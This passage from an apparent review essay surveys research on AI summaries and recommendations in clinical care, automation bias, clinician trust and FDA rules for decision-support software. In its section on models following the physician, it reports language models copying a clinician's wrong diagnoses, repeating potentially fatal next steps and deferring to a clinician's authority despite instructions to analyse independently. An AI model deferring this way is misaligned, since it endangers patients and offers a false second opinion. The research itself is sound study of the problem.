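*DistillNote* (2025) tested AI-generated summaries of clinical notes by using them to predict heart failure. The summaries were 36% to 79% shorter than the full notes, but predictive performance was only 1.2% to 4.0% lower. This is a better test than counting errors because it measures whether the summaries keep the information needed for a judgment. But it covers only one judgment, and a summary that includes everything about the heart could still omit a drug allergy. Clinicians who compared the summaries described the most condensed ones as sufficient for clear cases.

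### Starting from the summary

Few studies have examined how summaries affect the clinicians who read them, and most of those measured time. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 outpatient clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds reviewing the chart for each visit before they had the summaries and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterward. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the summaries may explain the 18-second decrease.

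*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* had a stronger design but only eight participants. The physicians answered questions about patients' charts with and without AI summaries, in random order. The summaries did not save them significant time, but all eight said they were likely to use such a tool. Some ignored the summaries entirely after noticing what looked like small inaccuracies. Clinicians can therefore under-rely on a synthesis as well as on a recommendation.

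In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals who work to reduce patients' cardiac risk looked at data that patients had collected themselves, with or without an AI summary. Many of those with a summary read it first, then opened particular graphs to check it. One said that after reading the summary, "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it".

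This habit catches false statements but can miss omissions. A doctor who read the second summary of the girl's record would look up the ultrasound and the painkiller, find both, and perhaps never see that her pulse had risen. Readers may be more likely to stop there if they regard a synthesis as objective, as one resident in the trauma experiment did. The study was exploratory and did not measure clinical performance, so it can't show how often the habit leads to mistakes. The two studies of time can't show this either, because neither tested whether summaries changed diagnoses or treatment.

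### Should the physician or the AI go first?

Experiments on advice from language models do measure decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them.

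The system could then compare the physician's diagnoses with its own in a table and criticize each one. Everett and colleagues call this table a synthesis, but it combines two opinions instead of organizing the patient's data. Both groups received a full set of recommendations.

Graders scored each answer without knowing where it came from. Their 19-point scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

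| Condition | Average score | Gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0–9.6) |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7–15.0) |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The order made no significant difference to the overall score (3.0 points in favor of AI first, −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher (1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. They were also about a minute faster per case, though not significantly so. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians who used an AI system while reasoning did about as well as those who consulted it afterward, and sometimes better.

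The AI's contribution to the physician-first group's gain is somewhat uncertain because the 75% baseline comes from the same group's initial answers. Those physicians reviewed each case a second time with the AI's advice, and some might have improved their answers with the second look alone. A comparison group that revised its answers without AI would have separated the two effects.

Whether physicians saw the AI's answers before or after giving their own may have mattered little because the advice was good. Physicians who copied the AI's answers would have scored about 87%, so anchoring on them did little harm. When physicians answered first, consulting the AI raised their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. With a weaker model, the balance of gains and losses would be less favorable, and showing its answer first would be riskier.

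Everett and colleagues credit their design for much of the improvement. In an earlier study with the same cases, physicians who used an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve, although the AI alone did about as well as in the new trial. But greater familiarity with chatbots may also explain part of the gain, since 32% of physicians in the earlier study were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the new one.

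### Planted errors and physicians trained in AI

A trial published in NEJM AI in 2026 tested the effect of giving physicians flawed advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, its preprint, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. ("Automation bias" is over-reliance on automated advice.) They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

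| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the raw gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score corresponds to about 23 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the participants who consulted it, the gap among them on those cases was about 33 points.

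This seems far worse than the result of the trauma experiment, in which participants gave up only two of 31 right answers after seeing wrong advice. But those participants had already committed to an answer, while the physicians in Pakistan could read the recommendation before forming one. The physicians also read explanations in fluent prose, which may make an error more convincing than a one-line instruction would. Good advice may also have raised one group's scores while bad advice lowered the other's, and without a group that had no AI, it's unclear how much of the gap came from the bad advice.

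The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by bad advice that they are free to ignore. Every participant had received the training, so the trial could not measure whether it helped.

### When the AI follows the physician

Anchoring can also affect the model. Everett and colleagues compared physicians' initial answers with the AI's supposedly independent ones in a sample of 58 cases. When the physician answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers.

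*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model first produced diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

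When the clinician's reasoning was expert, the model's list included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis.

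The researchers then replaced the expert's reasoning with that of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. The models included the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 points less often, but the effect varied widely among models.

| Model | Change in how often the correct diagnosis appeared | Potentially fatal next steps repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 77.8% |
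| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points (range for the higher reasoning settings) | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 points | 11.1% |

The newer models resisted wrong diagnoses much better, so the results for GPT-4o are weak evidence about current systems. Harmful next steps remained more of a problem. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses hardly changed, but it repeated about one in nine of the suggestions that expert raters considered potentially fatal. A physician who saw such a suggestion repeated in the AI's list could easily mistake it for a second opinion.

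Lopez and colleagues reduced the problem by running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3% on average across all the models. Such a filter could also discard correct but unusual suggestions, so a hospital would need to measure that loss. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also restored accuracy in the three models the researchers tested this way, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

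The clinician's authority seems to influence models' answers, as does the content of the suggestion. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models all the evidence in a case and then suggested a wrong diagnosis, attributed to either a clinician or a layperson. On a set of questions based on a standard medical exam, average accuracy was 29.8% when the suggestion came from a clinician and 51.5% when it came from a layperson. Every model was less accurate with the clinician on every set of questions. Specialized medical models were also affected, and the accuracy of one, Med42-70B, fell from 71.7% to 14.1% on a set of skin cases.

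Deferring to clinicians is generally sensible because they are right more often than laypeople, but it makes a model less useful when the clinician is wrong. In the starting case of the accuracy formula, the clinician is right 56% of the time and the AI 75%, and advice adds 8.5 points. Suppose seeing the clinician's answer first raises the AI's accuracy to 95% when the clinician is right and lowers it to 50% when the clinician is wrong. The AI's overall accuracy is still 75%, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would not notice that the benefit of its advice had fallen to 6.3 points.

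A summary can lose its independence in the same way. If the girl's doctor types "possible spleen injury" before asking for a summary, the result may emphasize her tender abdomen and falling blood pressure, and the doctor may then read it as confirmation. As a precaution, the doctor can still write down an opinion first, but the system can withhold it from the model until the model has summarized or analyzed the case.

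### Summaries of emergency calls

The language-model study closest to the trauma experiment concerns the phone or radio call an ambulance crew makes before an injured child arrives. The hospital uses the call to decide how large a trauma team to assemble. Undertriage means preparing too little for a badly injured child, and overtriage means preparing too much for a less injured one.

Balaji, Fox and colleagues (2026) reported a review of 133 past calls about injured children in the Journal of the American College of Surgeons. Goldbaum (2026) describes their system in *Trauma triage is challenging*. A language model extracted details such as vital signs and how the injury happened from a call's transcript, then produced a structured summary with a recommended triage level. The summaries were about 80% shorter than the transcripts.

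The model triaged about as accurately as the trauma staff. When staff who had made a wrong decision saw the model's output, their odds of correcting the decision tripled. If the model was no better than the staff overall, the improvement must have come from the model and staff making different mistakes, or from the summary helping staff use information they had missed in the call.

The output combined a summary with a recommendation, so the study can't show which one led staff to change their decisions. Staff may have missed a paramedic's mention of falling blood pressure in the noise of the call, and a summary alone could have been enough to correct the decision. Or they may have changed their minds because the screen recommended a higher level. None of the other language-model studies compared a summary alone with the same summary plus advice either. The calls would suit this comparison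 well, since researchers could show half of the staff only the summary and the other half the summary with the recommended level.

The effect of tripled odds also depends on how many wrong decisions would have been corrected anyway. If 10% would have been, tripling the odds raises the figure to 25%, and if 30% would have been, to 56%. Goldbaum gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of right decisions that staff changed to wrong ones after seeing the output. Peter Kim, the study's senior surgeon, told Goldbaum that clinicians who see a recommendation alongside their own thinking "make better decisions", but whether they do depends on both numbers.

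## Interviews, observations and surveys on trust and preference

Experiments can measure how often doctors follow advice, but they rarely show why a doctor ignored it or what would have helped more. To learn this, researchers interview clinicians, watch them work and ask them to reason aloud. Most of these studies are small, and none of those below checked clinicians' decisions against a correct answer.

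### Help before the final decision

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse about a sepsis alert, which all six ignored. The alert is part of Epic, a widely used electronic record system, and warns staff when a calculated risk score passes a threshold.

The clinicians' main complaint was that the model's alarms came too late. An emergency physician said that relying on it would leave the team "three to four hours behind". The model needs measurements that nobody has entered when a patient arrives, so it often raised the alarm after doctors had started antibiotics. It also raised many false alarms, and hospital policy required staff to respond to each one. Most of the clinicians didn't know what to do differently when a score was high. Several wanted an explanation of the score. Epic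 already offered one, but it was so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it.

The clinicians described diagnosing sepsis as a process of forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and then deciding. The score addressed only the decision, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that clinicians saw it as a competitor. One participant doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change their decision but would have welcomed a simple prompt to consider sepsis. Another wanted help knowing which tests to order and when.

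The score was late and often wrong, which weakens this evidence against risk scores in general. Three of the six asked for an earlier prediction, and clinicians who dismissed this score might use one that was earlier and more accurate.

SepsisLab, the replacement that the researchers built, does include a risk score. It predicts the patient's risk over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and recommends up to five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty. A doctor can select a test and see how its result might change the prediction. SepsisLab therefore recommends tests but not treatment, much like the untested proposal for trauma care described earlier. Six clinicians who tried the prototype were keen to use it, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that it improves diagnosis.

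A doctor sometimes needs the test that settles a treatment decision rather than the one that removes the most uncertainty. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose risk is above 20%. If a test narrows the estimate from 50–90% to 65–75%, the patient gets treated either way. A test that narrows it from 10–30% to either 10–15% or 25–30% removes less uncertainty but determines whether the patient is treated.

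### Information that changed doctors' plans

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues examined which kinds of AI information affect a doctor's reasoning. They treat a display as a collection of "reasoning cues", separate pieces of information that can each influence a decision differently, rather than as advice to accept or reject. The line "Transfusion recommended" on the girl's screen contains two cues, because it presents transfusion as an option and also endorses it.

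The researchers observed six intensive care teams on morning rounds. They then asked 25 fellows (qualified doctors training in a specialty) to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Each fellow had no AI for one case and a different AI display for each of the other three. The AI information came from the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. The table lists the eight cues, with invented examples.

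| Cue | Example | Observed influence |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared with similar patients | Low blood pressure | None |
| Unusual features | History of heart valve disease | Doctors looked again at conflicting findings |
| Risk score | 50% chance of needing vasopressors | High or low scores raised confidence; middling ones encouraged doctors to gather information |
| Difference in risk under one plan | Fewer deaths with diuretics | Doctors chose between plans or thought of new explanations |
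| How often peers chose a plan | 5 of 100 similar patients | Common plans reassured doctors; rare ones caused second thoughts |
| Whether peers agreed on one plan | Most gave no vasopressors | Agreement settled close choices; disagreement suggested that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a plan | "Diuretics" on a list of options | Doctors considered the option |
| Recommended plan | Stop the second vasopressor | Doctors accepted it, adapted it or gave reasons for rejecting it |

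Merely mentioning a treatment may have strongly influenced the fellows' decisions. One patient, a man in his 70s, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, a display can influence treatment without recommending anything, as the girl's risk estimate might.

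Descriptive information also changed plans. For a woman in her 60s, one display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked into the contradiction, decided that her heart could tolerate more fluid, and planned to give more. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a liter. The model favored giving no fluids. The researchers did not assess which plan was better for her.

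Fellows readily accepted recommendations that matched what they already thought. All six who saw a recommendation to take the man off his second vasopressor agreed, but most of the fellows who hadn't seen it also favored taking him off. They rarely accepted a plan that contradicted their first assessment. More often they adapted it, for example by waiting to see how a patient responded to fluids before adding a drug. Physicians in the larger sepsis experiment behaved similarly.

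Most of the displays combined several cues. Only five or six fellows saw each display for a given case, so the study can't measure the effect of each cue separately. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest removing cues from the same display one at a time. In trauma care, that would mean adding a version with the risk estimate but no recommendation.

### A patient overview, a risk group or both

In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) tested an overview of the patient's data separately from a model's output. The participants were teams that plan colorectal cancer treatment at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway. The teams held four simulated meetings at each hospital, 16 in all, and discussed six past patients at each meeting. They had a free-text description, the same description with the model's risk group, a structured overview,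 or the overview with the risk group.

The model estimates the risk of dying within a year of surgery and sorts patients into four groups, from A (below 1%) to D (above 15%). Each group had its own package of care, such as preparation before surgery. The risk group was therefore partly a recommendation about how to prepare the patient, but not about whether to operate.

At each meeting, the team also assigned every patient to a risk group. Counting the published decisions shows how often the team's choice matched the model's:

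| | Model's risk group not shown | Model's risk group shown |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Structured overview | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The teams agreed with the model slightly less often when they could see its answer. If they had simply copied it, the right-hand column would show 24 of 24. All four displays covered the same 24 patients, so differences between patients don't explain the drop, but chance could, because the numbers are small. The hospitals also seem to have used the displays in the same order, so practice may have affected the later meetings.

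In the questionnaires, 67% of respondents preferred the overview and the risk group together. The 12 clinicians who gave interviews were less enthusiastic about the overview. Several considered the model the most useful part, and the researchers describe the overview as more "nice-to-have" than necessary. The interviewees valued consistency most. If the meeting agreed on a risk group, a frail patient would receive the same preparation whichever surgeon was in charge. Many surgeons thought that they, unlike their colleagues, were already close to the model's predictions.

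One case showed how a correct risk level can mislead. A woman with a bleeding bowel tumor needed repeated transfusions. Her severe anemia helped put her in group D, and the team debated whether to operate at all until a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Surgery would remove the cause of the anemia. The model estimated her risk after an operation but not without one, and a high risk is a reason to avoid surgery only if not operating is safer. Some participants wanted to see which factors raised a patient's risk, so they could tell whether those factors were treatable, such as anemia, or fixed, such as age.

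Simulated meetings are good for finding problems like this one, because researchers can hear a team argue about what a number means. The simulations can't show whether patients would do better, and Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for that. The lead author also trained the teams, ran the simulations and conducted the interviews, which may have discouraged criticism of tools that her group had developed.

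### Nurses, doctors and seniority

The two designs may suit different jobs. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia, for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*. Both hospitals used a score that converts vital signs into points by fixed rules. Staff had to respond to each level of the score in a particular way, from checking the patient more often to calling the emergency team.

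The doctors found the points arbitrary and preferred a probability of a specific event, such as heart or lung failure. The nurses were less interested in probabilities and more interested in recommendations for responding to each score. Blythe and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects the roles of the two groups, since nurses receive the alerts and doctors respond to them. A survey that pools nurses and doctors as "clinicians" could hide this difference, and its result would depend on how many of each answered.

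Yet experienced nurses were also the strongest critics of fixed responses. They had seen staff fail to call for help with a worrying patient because the score was below the threshold. A junior doctor described getting calls at night about a patient whose systolic pressure had dropped from its usual 95 to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90. These complaints are about mandatory action, which goes further than a recommendation. The nurses' two views are compatible if they want advice they are free to overrule.

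Blythe and colleagues note that the Utrecht researchers, who studied a similarly simple model, preferred to give recommendations. They suggest the Utrecht team was more concerned with prescribing effective treatment on time. The medical problems also differ. An anesthesiologist can give preventive drugs to most patients at high risk of nausea, whereas falling blood pressure may be due to bleeding, infection or a failing heart, and each needs a different treatment. Several participants warned that naming a diagnosis too early could produce tunnel vision. A nurse educator had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis when the patient had an unrelated problem.

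Participants said the scores had helped them most when they were new to clinical work. Junior staff also used the scores to justify calling a senior colleague. In the intensive care interviews, one clinician proposed a tool that would show standard treatment plans to people who hadn't memorized the guidelines. These comments suggest that recommendations help beginners most, but neither study compared the decisions beginners and experts made with recommendations. In the trauma experiment, trainees and senior doctors did not differ significantly in accuracy.

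### Sicker patients and harder decisions

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care. Of these clinicians, 75% would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for a patient who was deteriorating, and 44% for a critically ill patient or an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The researchers suggest starting with stable patients and moving to sicker ones as trust grows.

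However, five of the clinicians they interviewed also worked through a sepsis case, and these five were more open to AI for the harder decisions about later fluids, vasopressors and steroids. They saw little need for it in choosing the first fluids and antibiotics, which follow a protocol. Similarly, the intensive care clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted AI only to confirm that they were following the guidelines when decisions were routine, but wanted evidence from similar patients for decisions on which good doctors differ.

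These findings may not conflict, because a sick patient is not necessarily a hard case. Someone in shock may need an obvious treatment immediately, while the choice between two drugs for a stable patient may be close. Clinicians can also want help with a decision but not trust the help available. Their caution may be justified, because the sepsis model in the earlier experiment did worse on complex patients than on others, but not worse on the most severely ill. One fellow doubted there was enough data for AI to guide treatment in a patient with both sepsis and kidney failure caused by liver disease.

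None of these studies varied time pressure, so they offer only weak evidence about its effect. The trauma physicians surveyed by Mastrianni and colleagues mostly asked for a recommended intervention, while many of the intensive care fellows preferred evidence about plans they already had in mind. The difference may arise because trauma physicians have only minutes to decide, but the two groups also answered different questions. Several fellows wanted to form their own impression before seeing what the AI had flagged. One said they would consider an unusual heart rate only on a "second pass", if the patient was not improving, and a trauma team may not have time for that.

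Interruptions were a more consistent concern. An emergency physician in the Epic study estimated that doctors there already faced more than 20 an hour. In the Emory survey, 91% of respondents gave high importance to AI that doesn't disrupt their work, compared with 81% for clear recommendations.

### Does understanding produce trust?

In the same survey, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI system generates its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The two figures can't establish this because they come from different questions. A clinician could consider AI reliable and still trust it more after an explanation, or trust a system less after learning how it works. Also, 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in their clinical work, so many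 were predicting how they would react.

The researchers also showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts about switching a patient's intravenous fluid. Seven preferred an alert that explained the recommendation and linked to the research behind it. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, even though every survey respondent had rated transparency as important. One physician said that people were "burnt out by the term". Leaving out the term may make an alert more acceptable, but it hides information that a doctor needs to judge the advice.

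Clinicians ask for transparency in many studies. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies and found eight themes, including transparency, training, reliability, control over the system, and ethical concerns such as liability. Sixteen of the studies were purely qualitative. They are good evidence that these concerns are common, but not that addressing them would improve decisions. The experiments with biased models showed that greater trust is harmful when the system is wrong.

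### Patients' trust in a doctor who uses AI

Patients may learn that AI played a part in a decision, even though they don't see the doctor's screen. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the doctor used descriptive AI, which highlighted features in images of the eye. In others, the AI also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

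In the first experiment, with 489 participants, average trust in the decisions was 5.37 out of 7 with descriptive AI, 5.28 without AI and 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied whether the doctor assessed the images alone before looking at the AI's output.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
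|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlights, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlights, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis lowered trust when the doctor saw it together with the images, but trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI when the doctor had reached an opinion first. Many participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and some wanted the AI to act as an independent second opinion.

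Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust did, and in the first experiment it did not differ significantly between conditions. All four imagined visits ended with a worrying finding that called for action, so people may have decided to follow the advice to be safe, whatever they thought of how the doctor had reached it.

Most participants were students in their twenties, many of whom also had jobs, but two of the four eye conditions are more common in older people. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded the 22% of original respondents who failed a check on how the doctor had used AI. The main results were similar with these people included. But real patients may also miss such details, especially if the doctor mentions the AI only briefly.

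Patients' preferences may also conflict with using the advice well. Earlier experiments suggest that doctors who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to accept a correct suggestion. Asking doctors to answer before they see the advice could therefore reassure patients but reduce the benefit of an accurate system. With a less accurate system, the same order would also protect patients from its errors.

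### When preference and performance diverge

In the think-aloud study, many fellows agreed with something on the screen but said it had not affected their decision. Sivaraman and colleagues accepted this and did not count those cases as influence, but some of the fellows may have been mistaken, because people can't always tell what has influenced them. The researchers found the possible effect of mentioning diuretics because they could compare fellows who had seen the AI with fellows who had not. An interview alone doesn't provide that comparison.

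Clinicians may also prefer a design that works less well. Ten of the 11 clinicians who saw the mock fluid alerts preferred buttons to accept or reject the change over a design in which the software made the change unless the doctor cancelled it. Darla and colleagues warn that doctors may miss or postpone optional alerts, and call this the "preference-effectiveness paradox". Suppose the change is right for 90 of 100 patients and doctors accept half of the optional alerts, whether right or wrong. Then 45 patients benefit and five get the wrong fluid. If the software makes every change and nobody cancels any, 90 benefit and ten get the wrong fluid. Which design is better depends on how harmful the wrong fluid is and how often doctors would catch the mistake, which a preference survey doesn't measure.

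Stated trust is no more reliable as a guide, since the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. Bräuner and colleagues think the people who joined their study and its interviews were those most interested in the tool, and Darla and colleagues raise a similar concern about their survey.

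Interviews remain the best way to learn about problems such as an alert that arrives three hours late or an explanation that nobody can find. Researchers could test how well preferences predict performance by having clinicians use several displays on cases with known answers, rank the displays, and then see their own scores with each. Any changes clinicians made to their rankings after seeing the scores would show how much their original preferences had depended on mistaken beliefs about which display helped them.

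## Regulation and legal liability

Before selling either display, a developer has to know whether it is a medical device, because in the United States a device may need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other software does not. Whether a display is a device depends partly on whether it recommends an action, but often more on how quickly the clinician has to act.

### The US test

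The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The text, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- **Inputs:** it does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
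- **Medical information:** it displays, analyzes or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- **Support:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review:** it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

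Software can recommend a treatment and still be exempt from regulation, because Congress was more concerned with whether the clinician can check the advice than with whether the software gives it. Experiments that displayed the factors behind the advice give only mixed support to the idea that clinicians who can see its basis will catch its mistakes.

Two other exclusions cover software that only shows data, one for electronic records that work like a paper chart and one for displays of test results and device data. Neither applies if the software is meant to interpret or analyze the data. A synthesis that marks a pulse as "high, rising" arguably interprets the data, so it may have to pass a test that Congress wrote mainly for recommendations.

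FDA can also bring excluded software back under regulation. It must first find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

### FDA's 2022 and 2026 guidance

FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, but it is not legally binding. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, made a small correction to the January 6 version, which had replaced the 2022 version.

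| Type of output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| Single recommendation | Device | Still fails the support condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| Risk score | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some longer-term scores; it still regulates a score for the next 24 hours |
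| Support for a time-critical decision | Device | Device |

FDA treats single recommendations and risk scores more leniently mostly through enforcement discretion, a promise not to enforce the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA could have read the exemption more broadly instead. Either approach has the same result for developers for now, but FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

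The 2022 guidance argued that automation bias is more likely when software gives clinicians a single answer than when it gives them a list. The 2026 guidance omits this argument. The sepsis and radiology experiments provide little support for the argument, since lists did not protect clinicians from bad advice in either experiment.

The FDA has kept its position on urgent decisions but changed its legal reasoning. In 2022, it said that software for time-critical decisions failed the support condition. It now relies mainly on the independent-review condition, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. Some of its examples still cite both conditions.

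The regulatory attorney Brad Thompson argued in 2022 that the statute contains no limit on time-critical decisions, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. The exemption doesn't mention time, but when FDA decides whether to bring software back under regulation, the statute requires it to consider whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice. FDA can cite this as evidence that Congress cared about time. A developer can reply that Congress put the phrase in a procedure that requires evidence and public comment, and that FDA skips this procedure when it treats all urgent software as a device.

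The guidance also leaves important terms undefined. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not explain when a decision is time-critical or how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger similarly note that FDA regulates risk scores that predict a heart attack within 24 hours but not those that predict "future" cardiovascular events, and gives no cutoff between the two.

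### The trauma displays under the test

No published FDA decision covers the trauma displays, so the table below applies the guidance to the girl's two screens.

| Condition | Information synthesis | Information plus recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Probably met if staff enter separate readings; not met if the software analyzes a continuous stream | Same |
| Medical information | Met if the inputs condition is met | Same |
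| Support | Probably met, as a patient summary | Not met, because it gives a specific treatment output |
| Independent review | Uncertain | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Likely status | Uncertain | Device |

FDA would fairly clearly treat the design that adds a recommendation as a device. One of its examples of a device analyzes a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of the heart drug digoxin, estimates the likelihood of poisoning, and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. The girl's screen similarly estimates the likelihood of bleeding and recommends blood.

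Enforcement discretion would not help, because the software would still have to meet the independent-review condition. Even without the time pressure, the developer would have to show that only one option was clinically appropriate. This is hardest to show in borderline cases, on which the physicians who reviewed the charts for the trauma experiment sometimes disagreed. Enforcement discretion would therefore not cover many of the decisions on which doctors most want advice.

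The synthesis is harder to classify. FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can be exempt, along with software that flags out-of-range results when a doctor orders a drug, using limits set by the laboratory or a clinician. Both resemble the colored marks on the girl's screen. The developer could also argue that the independent-review condition is about recommendations, and a synthesis makes none. But FDA says that software functions "intended for a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" do not meet that condition, and a trauma display is intended for such decisions.

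The source of the vital signs also matters. FDA regards routine readings taken at separate times as medical information and repeated measurements as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between them. Two heart rates, one from the ambulance and one from the emergency department, probably aren't a pattern. Another of FDA's examples of a device is software that analyzes hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. A synthesis updated every few seconds from the bedside monitor would be more useful to the team than one that relied on a nurse to type in readings, but it would also be more likely to be a device.

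A developer who wanted certainty could remove the marks, the trends and the shock index and show only the recorded values. The display would then have a good claim to the exclusions for plain data, but it would lose the features that most physicians in the design interviews wanted.

Under another provision, the exclusions don't limit FDA's authority over "software used in the manufacture and transfusion of blood and blood components". This probably refers to systems that blood banks use to test, match and track blood, but the wording is broad enough that a developer of transfusion decision support would want legal advice.

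If only the recommendation is a device, FDA cannot regulate the synthesis as a device just because both are in the same product. It can, however, consider how the synthesis affects the safety of the recommendation. It has good reason to do so, because a mistyped blood pressure can make both the table and the model's recommendation wrong.

Urgency can affect a tool's regulatory status more than the choice of design. The PROMPT-HF alert recommended guideline drugs for heart failure during clinic visits. It could probably qualify for exemption, since FDA's examples of exempt software include one that lists guideline treatments for heart failure. The REVEAL-HF alert's estimate of death within a year resembles a risk score for lung transplant patients that FDA does not actively regulate. A synthesis for a trauma team makes no recommendation, but its status is less certain than that of either heart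 failure alert because the team must act urgently.

### What independent review requires

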